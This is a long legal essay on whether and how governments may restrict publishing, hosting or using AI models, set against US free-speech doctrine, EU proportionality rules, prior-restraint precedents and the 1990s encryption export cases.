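# Constitutional and legal limits on governments restricting domestic access to AI models

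## What it means to restrict access to a model, and the legal tests

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, inside the country or out, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That evening it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The models stayed off until the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month (Willison, 2026).

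The legal question is whether a government may stop people inside its own borders from publishing, obtaining or using an AI model, and if so under which law. Lawmakers wrote very little of the relevant law with AI in mind. In the United States, it consists mainly of the First Amendment's free speech guarantee, some older statutes on exports and national emergencies, and court decisions about newspapers, draft cards, encryption software and, lately, TikTok. The European Union does have a statute about AI, the AI Act, and judges can test the Act and the national measures that apply it against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

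### What a government can cut off

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the architecture (the design that determines how the numbers combine) and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone may download and run them. Others offer only hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's servers and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models, so Anthropic could withdraw them in an evening.

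A provider can end access to a hosted model within hours and restore it nearly as fast. To restrict an open-weight model effectively, a government has to act before the weights are uploaded, because afterwards copies sit on private machines in many countries and an order to the developer would not remove them. The distinction between hosted and open-weight models also matters legally. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, since the weights never leave the company's servers, but would apply to the company's own foreign employees.

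Three test cases cover most of what a government might try:

- Case A is an order not to publish a model's weights.
- Case B is an order to switch off hosted access to a model.
- Case C is a ban on residents downloading or running a model.

Case A applies to a developer or researcher who has something to publish. Case B applies to a company that runs a service, and its users lose access to the model without being ordered to do anything. Only case C restricts what users themselves may do, and it is probably the hardest to enforce, because a downloaded model can run on a machine with no internet connection.

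Users may have a claim of their own in any of these cases. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) lists the right to receive speech, as well as to distribute it, among the interests the First Amendment protects. The decision concerned a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or have it shut out of the United States, and it is the closest recent American ruling to case B.

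### Authority first, then rights

A court that hears a challenge to such an order must decide whether a statute gave the official the power to issue it and, if so, whether a constitution or charter of rights forbids this use of the power.

When a case can be decided on either a statute or the Constitution, American federal judges consider the statute first and, if they can, decide the case on that alone. Justice Louis Brandeis stated this rule in a 1936 opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Constitutional Avoidance Doctrine* (2022) calls it the last resort rule and illustrates it with *Bond v. United States*. Carol Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door knob of her husband's lover, causing a minor thumb burn, and federal prosecutors charged her under a law that implements the chemical weapons treaty. Bond argued that the law exceeded Congress's powers and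 that it did not cover what she had done. The Supreme Court agreed that it did not cover her conduct, and did not decide the constitutional question.

A company that defeats a restriction because the government lacked statutory authority may win only temporarily, since a legislature can supply the missing power and leave the company with a harder constitutional argument. This happened to TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump invoked an emergency-powers statute to prohibit dealings with the app's owner. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because the statute did not authorize them. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok, which removed the question of authority, and the company lost its free speech challenge.

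Whether any current statute gives the government power over AI models is disputed. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress on questions of great economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of its own powers. On that basis, Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency had the authority at the time to restrict the publication of weights or access to a hosted model. They work at organisations concerned with AI safety and would like such restrictions to survive in court, so their conclusion is contrary to their preference.

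Nine months later the Commerce Department restricted two hosted models anyway, most likely, in Rozenshtein's view, under export-control law. Rozenshtein finds that basis plausible on its face, and strongest for the weights. It is much less clear whether a foreigner's remote use of a model counts as an "export", so the same statute may cover the weights but not remote use.

### How American courts weigh a limit on speech

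The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", but courts apply it to every level of American government. They have never read it as an absolute ban, and they require the government to justify some kinds of law more strongly than others.

A content-based rule targets speech for what it communicates. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court described two kinds. Some rules are content-based on their face because they single out speech by its topic, message, function or purpose. Others look neutral, but the government either cannot justify them without referring to the content or adopted them because it disliked the message. A rule that does none of this is content-neutral. In Mark and Scher's examples, a ban on cannabis imagery in public service announcements is content-based, while a ban on televised announcements after 10 pm is content-neutral.

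Content-based rules face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that it restricts neither much more nor much less speech than the interest requires. Governments usually lose, but the federal appeals court in the TikTok case assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. Strict scrutiny does not apply to a few traditional categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation.

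Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government need not choose the least restrictive method, and courts give its judgment considerable deference. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to force the company to hand over the data of its 170 million American users because it had better ways to spy. The Court accepted Congress's judgment as a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, without deciding how likely China was to do this.

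Laws that do not burden speech face only rational-basis review, which requires little more than a sensible connection to a legitimate aim. So a government that wants to restrict a model would much rather regulate conduct than speech.

The standard test for restrictions on expressive conduct comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft registration certificate in 1966 to persuade others to oppose the war, and was convicted under a law against destroying such certificates. The Court upheld the conviction because the draft system needed the certificates, regardless of what burning one was meant to express. It held that such a rule is valid if it is within the government's constitutional power, it furthers an important or substantial interest, that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the incidental limit on speech is "no greater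 than is essential" to the interest. Although the last requirement sounds strict, later courts have applied it leniently, and the test now amounts to intermediate scrutiny.

A government cannot benefit from this test simply by labelling speech as conduct. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and described the law as a regulation of treatment. The counsellor who sued did nothing but talk to her clients. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (31 March 2026), the Supreme Court held that the law regulated speech as applied to her, and that the lower courts had been far too lenient in applying rational-basis review.

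The Court held that a law that incidentally limits speech can avoid strict scrutiny in two ways. Either the speech is integrally tied to unlawful conduct, as an offer to sell contraband is, or the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. The Court's example of the second is an ordinance against outdoor fires, which remains valid even when someone wants to burn a flag.

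### Prior restraint

The timing of a restriction matters separately from content. A prior restraint is a government order or licence rule that stops speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an injunction against printing an article, from an administrative one, which requires the speaker to get a licence first.

American courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional. The test lawyers usually quote, from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, requires the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. This is a heavier burden than ordinary strict scrutiny, under which a serious future danger can be enough. Courts may uphold a licensing scheme if it has procedural safeguards: clear standards for approval, quick decisions,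 access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Mark and Scher add that a content-neutral scheme needs fewer safeguards.

Prior restraint doctrine most clearly applies to Case A, provided that weights are speech. Its application to Case B is less clear. An order to switch off a service would stop whatever the model would have written next, and Mark and Scher would treat a licence requirement for hosted access as an administrative prior restraint. But the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to the 2024 TikTok law, which in practice threatened to shut a service down. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and tied it to foreign control of an app that collects personal data, so the ruling lends limited support to an order against a domestic company's model.

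### A law against models that can write exploits

Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish "any model that can write exploits". An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer or take it over. Suppose also that a court accepted that publishing a model's weights is speech, a point lawyers dispute. Because Congress passed the law, no agency's authority is in doubt, and the only remaining question is whether the law violates constitutional rights.

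A challenger would call the law content-based because it picks out models by what they can write, and sorting speech by its function counts as sorting by content. The government would probably meet the first requirement of strict scrutiny, because the security of computer networks is a compelling interest. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack.

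The law fails on tailoring. Nearly any capable coding model can write some exploit, and the same ability lets a defender find a flaw and fix it. Anthropic made this point when it objected to the June order. The company was hardly neutral, but the point holds regardless, because attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw. The law would forbid almost every useful open-weight coding model to stop the few that give attackers serious help, yet it would still allow hosted models with the same skill and let people publish exploits.

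A better draft would set a measured threshold, such as the ability to break into defended networks without human help. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing such definitions from the risk frameworks AI companies already publish, and they note that narrow tailoring does not have to be perfect.

The government's lawyers would argue that the law is content-neutral because Congress wants to stop people from running the weights to break into computers and does not care what the weights communicate to a reader, especially since hardly anyone can read them. If the court agreed, it would apply intermediate scrutiny. The words "any model" would still be a problem because they burden so much harmless software, but the government would no longer have to show a close fit, and the court would give weight to Congress's predictions about attacks. The provision would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny but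 might have an even chance under intermediate scrutiny.

So the outcome depends largely on whether the restricted material is labelled speech or conduct, and that label is contestable. *Chiles* helps the challenger, who can argue that text does not become conduct merely because a legislature finds it dangerous. The government can answer that a counsellor's words act on a listener's mind, whereas an exploit acts on a machine with no listener in between. Mark and Scher report that courts have often sided with the government in disputes over software, and have treated limits on code as content-neutral because they targeted what the code does.

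### Proportionality in Europe

European Union law applies a single test rather than tiers of scrutiny. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights governs limits on any Charter right, including the freedom of expression and information in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. A limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and genuinely serve an objective of general interest recognised by the Union or protect the rights of others. It must also be proportionate, so judges ask whether the measure is suitable (it helps achieve its aim), whether it is necessary (no milder measure would work as well), and whether its burden is excessive for what it achieves.

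European courts consider whether the government had authority to issue an order as part of the rights test, whereas American courts treat this as a separate question. If a European judge finds that an order has no proper legal basis, that alone establishes a breach of the right.

On the exploit law, that judge would not first need to decide whether the rule is content-based. The argument would move fairly quickly to necessity, meaning whether a less restrictive rule would suffice, a question American courts do not ask of content-neutral laws. Covering "any model" would be hard to defend when a capability threshold was available, though the outcome is not certain because EU judges give legislators wide discretion on complex technical matters. The Charter binds the Union's institutions, but it binds member states only when they are implementing Union law. Purely national measures are instead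 reviewed under national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights, using a broadly similar test.

### Companies that withhold a model

The First Amendment's speech guarantee limits governments and does not oblige a company to offer its model to anyone. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026 but, as the German broadcaster DW reported, kept Mythos 5 mostly for organisations it had vetted. An American researcher whom the company refused access to Mythos 5 that week would have had no First Amendment claim against it.

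An American who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June was in a different position, because a government order led to the loss. But the order concerned foreign nationals, and Anthropic chose to switch the model off for everyone. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court noted that the number of causal steps between a regulation and the burden on speech may affect whether the First Amendment applies. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied in that case.

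## Prior restraint and government secrets, 1931 to 1979

The American presumption against prior restraint goes back to a case about a Minneapolis scandal sheet. In the autumn of 1927, *The Saturday Press* published nine issues alleging that a gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging, that the police chief shared in the graft, and that the county attorney knew and did too little about it. The county attorney sued under a 1925 Minnesota law that allowed a judge to close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance, and he won. The judge permanently barred the publisher, Near, from publishing such a paper under any title, and he could be jailed for a year if he disobeyed.

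Near appealed, and in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the law was unconstitutional as the state had applied it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes objected that a publisher would have to satisfy a judge of his truthfulness and good motives or stop printing, which he called "the essence of censorship". He drew on the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who held that press freedom meant the state could not stop a publication in advance but could punish an unlawful one afterwards. The officials Near had attacked could still sue him for libel.

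Hughes allowed some exceptions, including obscenity and incitement to violence. He also wrote that no one would question that a government at war might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". This wartime exception was not part of the holding, because *The Saturday Press* had not published military secrets, but in 1979 a federal judge extended it to a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

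### What a licensing scheme needs

Near had published before a court stopped him, whereas a licensing scheme requires everyone to ask permission first, including people with nothing objectionable to show. Maryland required exhibitors to submit films to its Board of Censors for a licence. An exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have licensed the film.

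In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction out of concern about delay, without forbidding film licensing altogether. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor, whose job is to censor, may care less about free expression than a judge does, and that a slow or expensive appeal makes the censor's refusal final in practice. Maryland's law set no deadline for the board. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the exhibitor waited four months for a first court ruling and six for a final one. The state's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, so the board had evidently been refusing films it had no right to refuse.

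Brennan therefore required procedural safeguards. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court, so that the exhibitor does not have to sue. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest workable time, and the court must decide promptly. Brennan pointed to New York's procedure against obscene books as a model. It provided for a hearing one day after the two sides had joined issue and a ruling within two days of the hearing's end. Requiring a licence to release an AI model would raise the same questions about deadlines and the burden of proof.

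### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began printing a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers four days later, by six votes to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In an unsigned opinion of three short paragraphs, the Court repeated the presumption against prior restraints and concluded that the government had not overcome it, but did not explain what would have been enough. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions.

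Justice Hugo Black, joined by William Douglas, believed that no court could ever stop the press from publishing news. He read the First Amendment's words "no law" literally and considered "security" too vague a word to override them.

The test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage comes from Justice Potter Stewart. He was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted to allow publication because he could not say that disclosing any of them would surely cause such damage.

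Only Byron White joined Stewart's opinion, and he also wrote his own on different grounds. He was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he voted for the newspapers because Congress had never authorised courts to block publications of this kind. He would not approve such orders "without congressional guidance and direction". White also warned the newspapers that they could still be prosecuted. He listed the espionage statutes that might apply, and he would have had no difficulty upholding convictions under them on facts too weak for an injunction. Justice Thurgood Marshall made the argument about Congress more forcefully. In 1917, with the country already at war, Congress had refused to give the president power to forbid such publications, and Marshall thought a court should not grant that power itself.

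Brennan set the strictest test short of Black's absolute ban on prior restraint. Even to get a temporary order, the government would have to prove that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause a harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He left open whether courts might, in peacetime, suppress information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust".

The three dissenters objected largely to the haste. Princeton University's *The Pentagon Papers Case* quotes Justice John Harlan calling the Court "almost irresponsibly feverish" and Justice Harry Blackmun observing that the First Amendment is only one part of the Constitution.

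Stewart's formula thus had two votes. It has lasted partly because Black, Douglas and Brennan all wanted something at least as strict, so a government that failed Stewart's test would have lost five votes of nine. But White and Marshall both relied on the absence of a statute. If Congress had passed one and those two had sided with the dissenters, the government would have had a majority. The 1971 ruling therefore protects much less when the government can rely on a statute, as it did in 1979.

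### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had an article ready by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine maintained that he had used only information a diligent reader could find in public sources. The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to have its technical accuracy checked. Officials replied that a significant part of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused and announced that it would publish unless a court stopped it.

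On 9 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a temporary order. On 26 March he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which is meant to hold until a case is finally decided. He knew of no earlier case in which an American court had restrained a publication in this way.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "restricted data" as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified the data. It is a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and the government may seek an injunction to prevent the disclosure. The definition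 makes no exception for information that private people work out for themselves. Under the government's theory, which Goodale (1979) explained to New York lawyers that month in *‘Born Classified’*, it did not need to show that any official had classified the information, or that anyone had leaked or taken it.

Warren first had to decide whether the article contained any secrets. He found that it contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the open literature, and the physicist Hans Bethe had made a similar sworn statement. Some of the material was public, but Warren also considered the skill needed to choose and assemble it. As an example, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

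Judge Robert Warren did not think Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, noting that the work takes heavy industry and a group of gifted scientists. But he worried that the article might help a medium-sized nation build the weapon faster by sparing it the blind alleys that had slowed others. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

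The magazine cited the Pentagon Papers case. Warren answered that those papers were historical documents whose release threatened little except embarrassment. He said the most vital difference was that the government now had a specific statute. He read the Act's words "communicates, transmits or discloses" to include printing in a magazine, though a judge in the 1971 litigation had read similar words in the espionage law to exclude publication.

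He then compared the two mistakes he might make and found a "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, whereas wrongly letting it print "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He concluded that the technical passages were like troop movements in wartime and fell within the *Near* exception, and that the public could debate nuclear weapons without them.

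The weak point is the evidence of harm. Warren formally found that publication would do the damage that Stewart's test requires, but in his more detailed findings he concluded only that the article *could* let a nation move faster and *could* materially shorten its work. Brennan had rejected this language of "could" and "might" in 1971. The ruling relied on the size of the possible harm rather than its probability. That is reasonable for hydrogen bombs, but as a rule of law it favours the government whenever officials can describe a terrible enough harm.

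The order restricted speech as well as publication. The Progressive's editor, Erwin Knoll, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that he could not discuss the article's specific contents or confirm or deny what others had published, which made it hard to explain the case to the public.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. By then it had learned that the government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Warren refused. He held that an official's error had not put the reports into the public domain, and he could not tell whether a foreign scientist or agent had read them. He dismissed newspaper and magazine stories that hinted at the secret as speculation.

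Other newspapers published the information, the government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that the ban lasted six months and nineteen days. Warren had expected the Supreme Court to settle the matter, but because the government dropped the case, no appeals court ruled on his reasoning, and one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

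### Secrecy orders on inventors

The government needed a court order to stop *The Progressive* from publishing, but under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 it can bar a private inventor from disclosing an invention without a judge's approval. Congress passed the Act to extend wartime controls on patent applications into peacetime, because a patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it.

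Staff at the patent office screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is secret. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, found that the 1971 list, the most recent that the government has released in readable form, included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. When an application may be sensitive, the office sends it to a defence or other agency. If the agency's head considers publication harmful to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the patent office's notice in the Federal Register (2025). In Inventors Digest's *Top Secret Patents*, a patent official said they knew of no occasion when the office had not followed an agency's recommendation.

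Once the order is issued, the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention may not disclose it, and the patent cannot be granted while the order is in force. Wilful violation can bring up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime the government must renew the order every year. An inventor may petition to have it lifted and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though often without knowing what concerned the agency.

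The Act also provides for compensation. Once the patent office finds the application otherwise fit for a patent, the inventor can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order, and sue if the agency refuses. The inventor can instead sue after the patent issues, which cannot happen while the order stands. Either way, the inventor must prove what a secret, unsold invention would have earned. In a 1980 report, a House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", and Nestor agrees.

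At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, 356 of them new, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Most cover work by government employees or contractors, who have weaker grounds to object. The constitutional problem lies with orders imposed on private inventors who had no government support, which officials call "John Doe" orders. The patent office issued 25 of those in 2023 and none in 2024.

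The procedure seems unlikely to satisfy the *Freedman* safeguards, because the agency never has to go to court, no judge has to rule by any date, and the burden falls on the person silenced. Nestor adds that the information starts with a private citizen, whereas the Pentagon Papers were the government's own. She nonetheless expects that the Act as a whole may be constitutional, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify secrecy, and that a single inventor with a harmless device would have a better challenge.

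That challenge has hardly ever reached a judge. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no First Amendment suit over a John Doe order. Nestor searched legal databases in 2025 and found two cases that raised a First Amendment claim against a secrecy order. In one, the inventor could not identify any order. The other concerned a device to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The Air Force had lifted that order by the time the inventors got to court, and in 2015 a federal judge in Michigan held that their injury was in the past and that the court had no power to hear the speech claim.

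Suing earlier is no easier. An inventor who expects a secrecy order must show that it is imminent, and the criteria for issuing one are secret. An inventor already under an order can sue, but the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and sometimes ends the case. In 1958 an appeals court accepted that a closed trial could be held if it posed no serious risk of revealing military secrets. A case of this kind may exist under seal.

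The Act has a large gap because it applies only to people who seek patents. The director of the National Security Agency acknowledged to the House committee that an inventor who had published in an academic journal instead would have faced "no question of a secrecy order". The Act likewise does not cover a developer who uploads model weights without filing a patent application.

### What the government would have to prove about weights

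Suppose the government sued to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights (test case A), and the judge accepted that weights are speech and followed Warren. The government would first want a statute. The Atomic Energy Act would not apply, except conceivably to a model whose weights would reveal actual weapon designs. Mark and Scher suggest the Act as a precedent for a law allowing officials to classify AI research, including research done outside government. They accept that such classification would be a classic prior restraint, and that its defenders might have to convince a court that AI that escapes its developers' intentions meets Stewart's test. Without a statute, the government could cite only Warren's alternative holding that the danger alone justified an injunction, which conflicts with the 1971 ruling.

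The facts would matter as much as the statute. Warren asked what Morland's article added to the open literature, so a court would ask what the model adds to those anyone can already download. If an equally capable model were available, the case would probably collapse as the 1979 case did. Otherwise, the government would have to show that the addition materially shortens somebody's path to a catastrophe, which would be harder to prove than irreversibility. Warren had statements from the Secretaries of State and Defense and an affidavit from Bethe. For a model, the government could present trials in which people attempt a dangerous task with and without it. A general claim that the model is powerful should not be enough.

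An order against a model's existing weights would be a much broader restraint than the one Warren approved in *Progressive*. The government there wanted only certain technical passages removed, and Warren relied on the fact that the magazine could make its whole political argument without them. Officials cannot delete a dangerous ability from a file of weights the way they can delete a passage from an article. A developer might retrain the model to weaken that ability, but the order would also suppress every harmless thing the existing model can do.

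The government would respond that a working model is different from an article. Morland's article could lead to an explosion only if a reader understood it and a foreign government with an industrial economy decided to build the bomb. A model can do part of the work for a user who understands very little, and breaking into computers requires no factory. The harm would therefore be more direct than the harm Warren considered. The government could also deny that it was suppressing ideas, because researchers could still describe the model in as much detail as they liked. The government could not have said this in 1971, when Brennan rejected its comparison with copyright because it was trying to suppress the ideas in the documents.

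The developer could reply that the harm still depends on what a user chooses to do, and that the usual remedy is to prosecute that user. Warren was willing to overlook a foreign government's intervening choice, but his case involved a hydrogen bomb. The government's argument also weakens its reliance on his opinion. If weights are a machine, *Near* and *Progressive* do not apply and the government needs only a valid regulation. If they are speech, it has to prove a danger on something like the scale that Warren feared. A competent government lawyer would argue both positions and hope to win on the first.

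## Code as speech: the cryptography export cases and what followed, 1990 to 2026

In the 1990s, when the government used export controls to restrict encryption software, American courts first had to decide whether software is speech or a machine.

### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, mainly armies and spies used it. The State Department put it on the United States Munitions List, which covers weapons and military equipment that cannot be exported without a licence. American agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and a senior State Department official warned the courts in a sworn statement that encryption could hide the communications of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

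Few people doubted the department's legal power to do this. The Arms Export Control Act let the president decide what belonged on the list and barred judges from reviewing the choice. Challengers therefore relied mainly on the Constitution.

Officials defined "export" so broadly that export controls applied to people who never shipped anything abroad. The definition covered showing or describing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. As Judge Betty Fletcher explained in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the rules also treated making encryption software available on the internet as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad. In practice, an American who put encryption code on an open web page for American readers needed a licence first. The State Department found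 one person in violation for posting an encryption program online, and Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email-encryption program PGP, became the target of a criminal investigation.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Congress had let the underlying export statute lapse in 1994, so the EAR then rested on the president's emergency powers. The move changed less than it seemed to, because the Commerce Department denied encryption software the EAR's exemptions for ordinary software that was publicly available, came out of fundamental research or was already on sale abroad.

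The Commerce Department's export rules exempted printed material. A book of encryption code could be exported without a licence, but the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM needed one. The department reserved the right to control printed code too, if a scanner could easily read it.

### The book and the disk

Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tested that distinction. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed the full source code of 14 encryption algorithms, more than a hundred pages in the programming language C. Source code is the text that programmers write and read. Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the book. The department said yes, because the book was in the public domain and outside its control, according to *Legal Cases* (2003), an archive on the dispute kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

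Karn then asked about a disk with the same code on it. After an internal appeal, the State Department (1995) told him that the disk was a defence article on the munitions list. His *Amended Complaint* pointed out that anyone could already copy several of the algorithms from servers outside the United States. A foreign reader could also have typed in the code from the book, so the licence requirement gained American intelligence at most the time needed to type a hundred pages.

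In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the federal trial court in Washington called the suit a classic example of how people invoke the courts needlessly. He dismissed the statutory claims and ruled for the government on the constitutional ones. He assumed for argument's sake that the First Amendment protected the code on the disk. He then treated the export rule as content-neutral because officials were concerned with what the code would do on a foreign computer, not what it communicated. He upheld the rule under the lenient *O'Brien* test for rules that burden expression incidentally, and declined to second-guess the executive's view that the disk needed export controls and the book did not.

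Judge Richey was willing to call code speech, but Karn still lost, so calling code speech does not by itself settle whether the government can restrict it.

Karn appealed, but authority over encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department before the appeal was decided, so in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. His lawyers at Venable (1998) were still filing briefs there in the summer of 1998. No appeals court ever ruled on his speech claim.

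### Bernstein and the licence

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The munitions rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short fixed-length output that is impractical to reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of any such function, which Bernstein thought made the distinction absurd. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

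Bernstein wanted to publish an academic paper on Snuffle, his encryption program, along with its source code and instructions in English that translated the code more or less line by line. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. In June 1995, after he sued, the department conceded that he could publish the paper without one. Judge Marilyn Patel, in San Francisco, ruled for him three times in 1996 and 1997, first under the State Department's rules and then under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). One of her objections to the EAR was that they singled out encryption from other software.

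On 6 May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, upheld her judgment two to one. Fletcher wrote the opinion, and her reasoning had three steps.

She first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing scheme without applying for a licence. Supreme Court precedent allowed this if the scheme gave officials wide discretion and had a close enough connection to expression. The discretion was plainly wide, because officials decided each case by asking whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, which could mean almost anything.

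Fletcher spent longer on the connection to expression, because she had to decide whether source code is expression at all. Cryptographers had told the court that they explain their ideas to one another in code. Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, used square roots as an example. It is true that the square root of a number gives that number when multiplied by itself, but knowing this does not help anyone find one. An ancient method for finding one is to make a guess, average it with the number divided by the guess, and repeat until the answer is good enough. Code is an exact notation for knowledge of how to do something, such as this method. Fletcher compared code to the equations of mathematicians and the graphs of economists.

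The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly, without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel the protection the text would otherwise have. She remarked in a footnote that, by that reasoning, the Supreme Court might have decided O'Brien's case solely by asking whether his burning draft card had kept him warm.

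Finally, Fletcher considered whether the licensing scheme had the procedural safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of Maryland's film censors in 1965. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer the application to the president, but the president had no deadline. Internal appeals had to finish "within a reasonable time", and rejected applicants could not go to court. Fletcher held that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

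The victory in Bernstein v. Department of Justice was narrower than its reputation suggests. Judge Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral, because a licensing scheme that puts no limits on the censor fails either way. She also did not hold that the government could never require a licence for encryption code, so a scheme with firm deadlines, clear criteria and quick access to a judge might have survived. Nor did she weigh how dangerous the code was. The government never argued that publishing Snuffle would cause the direct and immediate damage that the Pentagon Papers test requires, but a government that believed a release would be catastrophic presumably would.

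One of her footnotes is more useful to publishers than the main holding. In it, she wrote that the government could not play down the burden by arguing that the rules covered only exports, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, not foreigners' right to listen. On that reasoning, an order that only bars foreigners from receiving something still burdens the American who wants to provide it.

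Judge T. G. Nelson dissented. He agreed that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but thought that most people who receive encryption code want to use it to encrypt things, not discuss it. He saw source code as a building tool and its export as conduct. The EAR also controlled encryption hardware but not printed articles, which suggested to him that officials were trying to regulate what the code did. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

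The two judges largely agreed about the code but disagreed about which users to count: Fletcher counted the scientists, while Nelson counted everyone who might download a copy. The evidence favored Fletcher, because Bernstein had filed many expert statements and the government had filed nothing to rebut them. A better-prepared government might have changed that. The third judge, Myron Bright, voted with Fletcher but wrote that Nelson had a point, and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

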